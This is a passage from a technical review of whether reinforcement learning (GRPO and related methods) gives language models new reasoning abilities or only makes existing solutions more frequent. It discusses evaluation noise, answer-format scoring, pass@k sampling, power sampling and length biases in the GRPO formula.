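Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, did retest the models. Prabhu worked on both audits, so they aren't fully independent. The team ran nine models with 20 random seeds each. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in sampling, so running a model with a new seed is like repeating the test. On AIME 2024, scores varied by up to 15 points between seeds. The test has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Switching to different hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points. The team recommends at least ten seeds for tests this small.

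Some reported gains disappeared under these conditions. The developers of Open-RS3, a small model, reported 46.7% on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from, a difference of about a third of a question. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 30.9% for Open-RS3 in its own standardized evaluation. Some reported scores held up in that evaluation. DAPO-Qwen-32B, for example, scored 51.6% against a reported 50.0%.

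Open-RS3, though, started from a model that had already learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add. Gains were more robust when training started from a base model. In the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, Oat-Zero-7B scored 79.4% on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% for its base model, and the spread between seeds was around one point or less. This is strong evidence that the gains from reinforcement learning are not all artifacts of careless testing.

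Even so, the Oat-Zero result partly reflected luck or test settings. Liu and colleagues reported 43.3% on AIME 2024, which is 13 of 30 questions in a single run. The average over ten seeds was 28.0%. With this figure, the trained model's average in the table would fall from 51.4% to about 48%, and its gain over the question-only prompt would fall from 13 points to about 10.

On AIME 2025, the trained model scored 8.8% and the base model 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting, meaning the training methods fit the older tests too closely.

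Contamination may also explain why models do better on older tests. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each problem and had them complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached the right answer on 58% of MATH-500 problems, but on none from AIME 2025. Some endings are easy to guess, and AIME problems are harder, so the 58% probably overstates how much the model had memorized. But the gap is large enough that a pre-test on MATH-500 without newer problems can't separate mathematical skill from memory.

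### Correct answers that the scoring program misses

Scoring can favor the trained model even when both models get the same questions and the same prompt. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while its trained version put B in a box. A scoring program that accepts only boxed answers marks the base model wrong and the trained model right, although they gave the same answer.

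Lyu scored the responses to 500 such questions twice. With the program that reads only boxed answers, training appeared to raise accuracy by 30.6 points. With a program that also recognizes answers stated in the text, the same responses showed a gain of 9.8 points. Across four pairs of base and trained models and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain shrank from 22.5 points to 4.0. Lyu attributes 82% of the original gain to answer format. When other language models replaced Lyu's program in reading the responses, the figure was 77%.

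The choice of program made little difference on free-form mathematics problems, because both the base and trained models boxed almost all their answers. A larger pair of models, with 32 billion weights each, also showed almost no format effect. The problem is most serious for claims that training on mathematics improved reasoning in other subjects.

### Where verification did become more common

Most of the evidence that base models already reflect on their reasoning comes from Qwen models, which may be unusual. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models from several families on about 8,000 mathematics problems each, rewarding only correct answers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label responses to olympiad problems for verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach), setting subgoals and trying cases one by one.

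Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B often showed these behaviors before training and changed little during it. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, verification became three to four times as common. Mistral-7B showed no such growth, and its longer responses were gibberish in several languages.

The evidence does not establish Zeng and colleagues' claim that reflection emerged "from scratch" in Mistral-Small-24B. Their training sampled eight responses per problem, or about 64,000 responses in one pass through the problems. If the base model reflected in just 0.6% of them, nearly 400 responses would contain reflection, and training could reinforce those that ended correctly. On a graph, 0.6% is hard to tell from zero. Still, a rise to 50% is an enormous change in behavior, and "already present" would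 describe it poorly.

Researchers also disagree about how to count reflection. Zeng and colleagues argue that keywords are only weakly related to it and prefer a model judge. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, found that model judges can show the opposite of the trends that human labelers see, and prefer to count words. They found that the trained Mistral-Small-24B used "wait" less than once per 100,000 tokens and didn't replace it with similar openers such as "hold on".

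Both findings could be right. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the trained model checks its solution by substituting it back into the original expression. When the check fails, the model writes "let's try another possibility". This is clear self-correction without the word "wait". But GPT-4o may also have labeled routine steps as verification, as GPT-4o-mini did in tests by Liu and colleagues. To find out, human readers would have to label a sample of responses from before and after training, without knowing which model wrote them.

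The two teams also disagree about how much this model's accuracy improved. Zeng and colleagues report a rise on MATH-500 from 43.6% to 70.6%, a gain of 27 points, while Kou and colleagues report a rise from 21.4% to 75.8%, a gain of 54 points. In their main comparison, Zeng and colleagues always took the base model's most likely token but sampled the trained model at a temperature of 1.0. They used the same settings for both models in a separate AIME 2024 test with 32 samples per question, and accuracy still rose from 0.5% to 13.1%, so different settings can't explain the whole improvement.

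### Already present, but changed by training

In the broadest check so far of where "wait" comes from, Kou and colleagues examined 18 models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of the 18 models "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. One trained model wrote it four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens. Large accuracy gains evidently don't require this word, and reinforcement learning seldom introduces it.

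When the base model already used "wait", training sometimes made it much more common. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released its successive training stages, reinforcement learning raised the rate from 5.07 to 12.68 per 1,000 tokens. Because the rate is per token, longer responses can't explain the increase. A different GRPO recipe, without the usual penalty for drifting from the base model, produced no such increase from the same starting point.

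Kou and colleagues also tested whether the timing changed. They took partial solutions in which every step was correct and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. The model then continued both versions. A reflective word within the next two sentences counted as a hit if there was an error and as a false alarm if there wasn't. The team measured how well the words distinguished the two cases with a standard formula:

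d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. d′ is 0 if reflective words are equally likely with and without an error, and about 1 if they follow 50% of errors and 16% of correct passages. After OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, reflective words distinguished errors from correct steps better than before. They also appeared more readily in general, including where nothing was wrong. A pre-test that checked only whether the base model ever wrote "wait" would have missed both changes.

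It is harder to determine whether training makes reflection more useful. In their pilot study, Liu and colleagues suggested that training turns superficial reflection into effective reflection, which would be a contribution even if training created no new behavior. They later examined R1-Zero, which reflects more often than its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. They chose questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. They report no matching comparison for DeepSeek-V3-Base, so it remains unclear whether R1-Zero's reflection is more useful than the base model's.

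## Sampling the untrained model many times

If a base model does something once in a hundred tries, a test with one response per question, or even eight, will usually miss it. Researchers therefore sample base models hundreds or thousands of times on the same problem. They argue that if the base model ever solves it, training only made an existing solution more frequent. The strength of this argument depends on the number of tries and on whether the right answers came from sound reasoning.

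### Estimating the chance of at least one success

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time will probably look impossible in a test with eight tries. In 256 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99.4%.

In practice, researchers don't know p. They could draw k responses and check whether any is correct, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use the standard remedy. They draw n responses, where n is at least k, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

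pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k that contain only wrong answers. In the earlier music example, 4 of 16 responses were correct. There are 1,820 ways to choose four responses from 16, and 495 of them include no correct one, so the estimate of pass@4 is 72.8%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Putting 4/16 into the first formula would give 68.4%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

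A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 23% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 256 tries. With 1,024 tries, the chance rises to 64%, or about 19 of the 30 problems in one year's test. With 8,192 tries, it is over 99.9%. Language models don't guess uniformly, so these percentages are only a rough baseline, as the randomly moving figure was in the pigeon study. But they show that almost any system can score well on this test if k is large enough.

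### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with the trained versions that Zeng and colleagues had released. They added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-Qwen-32B because of their high AIME scores, and tested further pairs on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. Both models in each pair got the same prompt without worked examples, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 16,384 tokens.

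The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. On AIME 2024, the two high-scoring trained models started up to 30 points ahead but lost that lead with more tries.

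The team also listed which AIME 2024 problems one base model and its trained version solved. The base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a published extract from a programming benchmark, the trained model solved 20 problems, 19 of which its starting model had also solved.

Training can make a model solve fewer problems, probably because it concentrates probability on the kinds of response that earn rewards most often, which makes rare alternatives even rarer. On Minerva, more problems had a success rate near 100% after training, but more also had a success rate of zero. In a longer run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% at step 150 to 42.5% at step 450, while pass@256 on new problems fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. Raising a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's helped slightly, but the base model still scored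 higher at large k.

The test would prove little if the base model came out ahead in every comparison, so Yue and colleagues included a distilled model, one trained to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Its curve stayed well above the base model's throughout. This positive control shows that pass@k can detect when training lets a model solve more problems.

The team's conclusion that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones is too strong for some of its data. In a comparison of six training algorithms, the base model solved 96.2% of MATH-500 problems within 256 tries, and the six trained models solved between 96.4% and 97.4%. On a harder test, the base model scored 69.1% and the trained models between 67.0% and 69.7%. The right-hand ends of the curves are also less certain, because n equals k there and the estimate is just a count of the problems the model solved at least once.

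In their larger test, Zhang and colleagues drew 512 samples for each of 120 AIME problems. Their trained model led the base model by at least 8 points up to 64 tries, but at 256 tries the two were nearly tied, at 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. A hybrid that used a small share of the trained model's tokens scored 67.5% at 256 tries. These results give good support to the claim that the base model catches up. Whether training shrinks what the model can solve depends more on the algorithm, the length of training and the benchmark.

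### Right answers from bad reasoning

Yue and colleagues knew that lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so they read responses by hand. They took grade-school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of tries and looked for at least one sound solution among the correct answers. They found one for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. For AIME 2024, they removed problems that the base model occasionally got right without showing any work, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution to five of six problems (excluding one ambiguous case) and the trained model to four of six. Luck evidently helped both models, but the AIME sample is tiny.

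Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, went further and changed the measure. Their CoT-pass@k (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written working) counts a response only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. The formula stays the same, with d, the number of such responses, in place of c:

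CoT-pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a base model reaches the right answer in 3 of 1,024 responses, each time because two mistakes cancel out. Its pass@1,024 on that problem is 100%, but its CoT-pass@1,024 is 0%.

The team compared DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model. The base model caught up on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 when measured by ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on both tests up to 1,024 tries when measured by CoT-pass@k. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data. The base model also soon found sound solutions on MATH-500 and another competition test, so training made less difference there. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

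Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the final answer alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of responses reason correctly, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed responses reach it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. Responses with correct reasoning get an average advantage of about +1.46 and flawed ones about −0.36, so training favors correct reasoning even though only the final answer is graded. But a flawed response that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. When the team repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly on nearly every attempt, yet many of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

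The main weakness of this work is its judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which the team used because there were too many long solutions to read by hand. They had it check each response several times, tried strict and lenient ways of combining the verdicts, and verified some difficult cases themselves. The judge could still be biased toward solutions that spell out every step, as those from trained models often do, and mark down terse but valid ones. As with the labels for reflection, a blind check by human readers could settle this.

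The AIME result seriously weakens the claim that the base model could already do everything the trained model does. It is also to be expected, since guessing at random would score 64% with 1,024 tries. But the result shows only that the base model found sound solutions to fewer problems than the trained model did within 1,024 tries, not that the trained model's solutions were out of its reach.

### Twenty-nine problems that training fixed

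Averages can hide results on individual problems. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) picked out 29 grade-school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The wrong answers came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. When the team sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

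| Tries per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved by the base model | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

For these problems, training clearly made an existing solution more frequent. But they were never very hard for the base model, which solved them nearly a quarter of the time on a single try. A few must have been harder than the average suggests, because if every problem had a success rate of 23.5%, the model would have solved nearly 99% of them within 16 tries instead of 91%.

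The team's choice of problems also favors this outcome. A model that solves a problem 40% of the time can easily get it wrong under greedy decoding, so any list of problems that training "fixed" will include many that the base model happened to miss. The result is weak evidence about competition problems that the base model solves once in thousands of tries.

Du and colleagues also found that longer training helped. In a separate experiment, apparently with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, accuracy had stopped rising. The team traced this to a schedule that kept shrinking the updates. They restarted from that point with updates of constant size and trained for another 2,000 steps. Accuracy reached 40.8%, whether or not they required the correct answer format. Before any reinforcement learning, it had been 5.0% with the format required and 30.0% with the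 format ignored. Better formatting therefore explains most of the gain when the format was required, but not about 11 points of it.

Du and colleagues call those 11 points a modest genuine gain in reasoning. They may be right, but they don't report sampling the untrained model repeatedly on the problems that account for those points, as they did for the 29. The untrained model might have solved those problems too, given repeated attempts.

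### Sharpening the base model without training

If reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on solutions that the base model already favors, a better sampling method might achieve the same thing without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* with power sampling, which raises the base model's probability for each complete response, p(x), to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With α = 4, a response twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

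Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately, so it is not the same operation. Suppose a model starts a solution with algebra 40% of the time and always continues in the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts by trying numbers and then continues in one of three equally likely ways. The algebra solution has a probability of 0.4, and each of the other three has a probability of 0.2.

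| Method | Chance of the algebra solution |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40% |
| Low temperature (first step to the power 4) | 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴) = 16% |
| Power sampling (whole solutions to the power 4) | 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 3 × 0.2⁴) = 84% |

Low-temperature sampling favors the more likely first step, even though it leads only to less likely solutions, while power sampling favors the first step that leads to the single most likely solution.

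Sampling from this distribution exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every possible response, which is impossible. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method:

1. The model drafts the next block of 192 tokens.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The software replaces the old version x with the rewrite x′ with probability min{1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)]}. The q terms correct for some rewrites being easier to propose than others.
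4. After ten such rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

The software never checks an answer. Karan and Du estimate that the method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a different sampler that draws from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster, with comparable accuracy.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and science and did slightly better in programming.

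| Method | MATH-500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from training, but lowering the temperature alone recovered 67%. Much of what looked like improved reasoning was therefore available by changing a single sampling setting. Power sampling's largest advantage over training, nearly 60 points, was in programming and came from another model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. That comparison is hardly fair, because the training covered only mathematics. GRPO also lowered the model's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so we can learn little from this result about what good training adds.

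Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on harder problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of three base models by 2.35 to 3.5 points, which was 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. This result looks much weaker than Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which is already fairly sharp. Compared with low-temperature sampling, Karan and Du's own gains on MATH-500 were only 3 to 8 points.

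On the AIME, power sampling didn't recover the gain. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 0.6 | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Greedy decoding | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Power sampling | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 23.1% | 22.9% |

With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling did worse than both greedy decoding and ordinary sampling on both tests.

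This is good evidence that power sampling, as researchers currently run it, can't replace training on hard problems, but weaker evidence that training does more than sharpen. The sampler worked poorly on long responses. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses got stuck repeating themselves. Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, so each block could be up to 512 tokens long instead of 192. Ten rewrites may not have been enough to get close to the intended distribution.

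Even a perfect power sampler would favor the base model's likely responses, while reinforcement learning favors correct ones. The two have similar effects only where the base model's most likely solutions tend to be right, which is less often true of AIME problems than of MATH-500. So if power sampling fails to match the trained model on the AIME, training may still have only made rare correct solutions common.

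Most research on bringing out abilities without training uses mathematics and programming. *NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) also used tasks from cognitive psychology. It compared Qwen3 models working through each question with a set of specialized prompts against the same models using the "thinking mode" they had acquired in post-training. With large enough models, the prompts matched or beat thinking mode in arithmetic, programming, reasoning about probabilities and learning from rewards. They fell short in tasks about taking risks and choosing under uncertainty. Thinking mode came from the whole post-training process, so the shortfall can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. It does suggest that results from mathematics may not carry over to other kinds of thinking.

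### Problems that the base model never solved

ProRL, a training run by NVIDIA researchers, is the best-known evidence on the other side. They reported that extended reinforcement learning on many kinds of task produced solutions that the starting model never found, however often they sampled it. That starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it wasn't strictly a base model.

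Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, reexamined ProRL one question at a time. Several of them had worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to play down its results. They sampled both models between 1,024 and 16,384 times per question, depending on the benchmark, and sorted 3,404 questions by which model ever solved them. These are the figures for the second version of ProRL:

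| Solved at least once by | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

Training therefore lost more than three questions for each one it gained. On some puzzles, the first version's advantage over the starting model disappeared with enough tries. It solved 96% of hard graph-coloring puzzles on the first try, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved all of them with 2,048 tries. On three other kinds of puzzle, including coloring graphs with 20 points, it was still ahead at the largest number of tries. On a task about counting animals' legs, it led 28% to 4% on the first try but trailed 30% to 40% after 1,024 tries.

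The 48 gains are the closest thing in this research to new abilities, but some may be due to luck. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 tries on average, a run of 1,000 tries will miss it 37% of the time. Two runs of the same model would therefore differ on some questions. Running the starting model a second time would show how many gains to expect from chance alone. Chance would produce about as many losses as gains, so it can't explain why losses were so much more common. It is also unlikely to explain why ProRL kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle.

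Some of the losses are suspect for the same reason. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of problems within 8,192 tries and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%. Random guessing would solve nearly all of them in that many tries, so we can learn almost nothing about reasoning from this comparison. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. This is consistent with reinforcement learning adding more where the starting model has had less practice, but it doesn't establish it.

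### What "new" can mean

No amount of sampling can show that an ability was absent. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so any finite string of tokens could appear, including a perfect solution to any problem. Yue and colleagues point out that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce the right reasoning. Training therefore could not produce anything new if "new" meant "previously impossible".

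Repeated failure sets an upper bound on a model's success rate. If a model fails n times in a row, its true success rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. No success in 256 tries means a rate below about 1.2%, and no success in 16,384 means a rate below about 1 in 5,500. The bound applies only to the prompt, temperature and token limit that the researchers used. Many teams also use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. This makes some strings impossible to sample even though the model gives them a nonzero probability.

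*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's "accessible support" as the behaviors it can produce in practice, rather than just in principle, with limited sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviors within that range more reliable, while creation extends the range. Any claim that an ability is "new" therefore has to state the limits used, because a behavior that is out of reach in 100 tries may be easy to reach in 10,000.

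They also show why training can produce a dramatic improvement by elicitation alone. When training maximizes reward with a penalty β for moving away from the base model, the ideal result is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is the base model's probability for response y and R(y) is its reward. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. With a factor of 100, a success rate of 2% becomes 67%, but a rate of one in a million becomes only one in 10,000. The first change would look like a breakthrough on a benchmark, and the second would go unnoticed. Many training recipes leave out the penalty, so the formula describes an idealized case.

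Some solutions are hard to reach because they require a series of unlikely steps. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, a complete solution appears about once in ten billion tries. With no correct sample to reward, training on that problem alone would probably never get started. Li and Liu argue that reaching such solutions requires changing which attempts the model makes, through methods such as search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a planned sequence of training problems, and other researchers train models to combine skills they already have. Ordinary training could also help if practice on solvable problems makes each of the ten steps more reliable. At 50% per step, the same solution would appear about once in a thousand tries.

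A paper claiming that training created an ability should therefore give the success rate before and after, the number of tries and the sampling settings. It should also specify what kind of user that number of tries is meant for, because a correct answer among k responses helps a user only if there is a way to identify it. ProRL's starting model did as well as the trained one on the graph-coloring puzzles when it had 2,048 tries and an automatic checker, but with one try and no checker, training raised the chance of a correct answer from 12% to 96%.

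## Checking whether the training formula lengthens answers

Sampling a base model many times can show which problems it could already solve, but it doesn't explain why responses get longer during training, as R1-Zero's did. Liu and colleagues trace part of this growth to two divisions in the GRPO formula.

### GRPO term by term

For each question, the model writes G responses. Training changes the weights so as to increase this quantity, averaged over questions:

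J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ]

where Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

- rᵢ is the reward for response i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Every token in the response gets the same advantage.
- |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i. The formula adds up the tokens' contributions and divides by this number.
- ρᵢₜ is the probability the model now gives to token t, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the response. The ratio starts at 1 and changes as the weights change.
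- The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a right answer had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% brings no further gain. Clipping has a bias of its own, which matters most when rewards are random.

Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but Liu and colleagues leave it out. While ρ is close to 1, each token's update is weighted by Aᵢ/|oᵢ|, ignoring the factor 1/G that all responses share.

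### Dividing by the length of the response

If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −1, dividing by length gives each token a push of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. The update makes both answers less likely, but it discourages the long one less. The next time the model gets a similar question wrong, its answer is therefore more likely to be long. For right answers of the same lengths with an advantage of +1, the pushes are +0.01 and +0.001, so the division favors the shorter answer.

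Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that this reasoning accounts only for the denominator. A longer response also has more tokens to add up, so both wrong answers above get a total push of −1. Their arithmetic is correct, but the bias remains. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so training has to push every token equally hard to weigh two wrong answers equally. Dividing by length makes the 1,000-token answer count a tenth as much as the 100-token one.

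It is less clear that this bias lengthens responses overall. The advantages in a group add up to zero. In the earlier music example, the four right answers had advantages of +1.73 each and the twelve wrong ones −0.58 each, so the two sets total about +6.9 and −6.9. The tendency to shorten right answers can therefore offset much of the tendency to lengthen wrong ones. For this reason, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the bias does not have a very significant effect in GRPO. If it does have an effect, the clearest sign would be a growing gap between the lengths of right and wrong answers.

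### Dividing by the spread of the rewards

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which weights questions differently depending on their difficulty. For example, a question with one correct response out of eight gets a different weight from a question with four correct out of eight.

| | One right of eight | Four right of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of rewards | 0.331 | 0.5 |
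| Right answer, before and after dividing | +0.875 → +2.65 | +0.5 → +1 |
| Wrong answer, before and after dividing | −0.125 → −0.38 | −0.5 → −1 |
| Total push, ignoring signs | 1.75 → 5.29 | 4 → 8 |

The division triples the advantages for the harder question and doubles them for the other. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because it gives more relative weight to questions the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right.

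The half-solved question still has the larger total push after the division, 8 against 5.29. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) and *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) both find that questions of medium difficulty dominate GRPO's updates. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) criticizes GRPO for concentrating on questions the model already solves reliably, but this apparent disagreement comes mostly from using different comparisons. GRPO gives very easy and very hard questions more weight than a formula that doesn't divide, but their total push is still smaller than that of medium-difficulty questions.

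Very easy and very hard questions also often contribute nothing, because all the answers in a group get the same reward. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of N contains both right and wrong answers as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ − pᴺ, where p is the probability that the model solves the question. If the model solves a question 2% of the time, only about 15% of groups of eight would be mixed. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each problem in a popular training set of about 40,000 and got mixed results on only 46.9% of the problems.

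### Training without the two divisions

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". In the code, they divided by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the response length, so that a token's effect on the update no longer depends on the length of its response.

The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, then tested both models on five benchmarks. Accuracy was similar, but under GRPO responses kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, while under Dr. GRPO they largely stopped growing. Wrong answers on the benchmarks were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. The team repeated the comparison with a Llama-3.2-3B model that had received extra pretraining on mathematics. With GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, which could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long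 reasoning. Dr. GRPO removed much of the increase in length without a loss of accuracy. The team published these results as curves, so the exact reduction in length is hard to determine.

This is good evidence that the formula can make responses longer without making the model more accurate. But responses also grew under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, so the bias explains part of the growth, mainly the late growth in wrong answers. The experiment also changed both the length division and the difficulty weighting, so it can't show how much each contributed to the difference.

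Several teams had reproduced the growth in length with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict how well a half-written response will turn out. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that the code did in all five open-source projects they inspected (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length. The PPO results therefore weren't independent evidence that longer responses come from better reasoning.

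### When the same division shortens answers

Dividing by length doesn't always push response length in the same direction. Liu, Yin and colleagues studied GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for the whole response and clips whole responses instead of single tokens. With their settings, clipping removed more wrong responses than right ones. The remaining updates came mostly from right answers, for which the division favors shorter responses. When they trained the same image-and-text model with each algorithm under otherwise identical settings, its responses got longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

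They then canceled the division by multiplying each response's contribution by its length. Responses grew about 50% longer, and accuracy rose.

| Model | Average length (tokens) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 → 3,940 | 11.8% → 14.7% | 11.2% → 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 → 11,014 | 76.7% → 83.6% | 59.2% → 76.3% |

Here the correction made responses longer, the opposite of the effect in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Liu, Yin and colleagues treat the added length as a sign of greater ability. Their results are compatible with that, but the new formula also let the model learn more from long responses, which could have raised accuracy even if many of the added tokens were useless.

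The training questions can also affect whether responses grow or shrink. In the same work, the image-and-text model's responses shrank under GSPO when it trained on one set of questions, and grew when the team added harder mathematics problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports a run with ordinary GRPO in which responses shrank almost to nothing. Anyone who attributes growth to the formula therefore has to show that the formula causes it with the algorithm, settings and data used.

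Researchers also disagree about what should replace the division. A popular option is to average over all tokens in the group at once, which gives each token the same weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the balance between right and wrong answers then depends on their lengths. If four right answers average 500 tokens and four wrong ones average 1,000, the wrong answers get twice the total weight. *VL Norm* (2025) also calls this averaging biased, and finds that dividing by a constant, as Dr. GRPO does, is unbiased but makes the updates noisier.

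Huang and colleagues tried both kinds of averaging with two models and two training sets. Averaging over the whole group gave higher peak accuracy in three of the four settings, while averaging within each response gave higher final accuracy in three. The largest difference was under three percentage points, so neither method is clearly better for accuracy.

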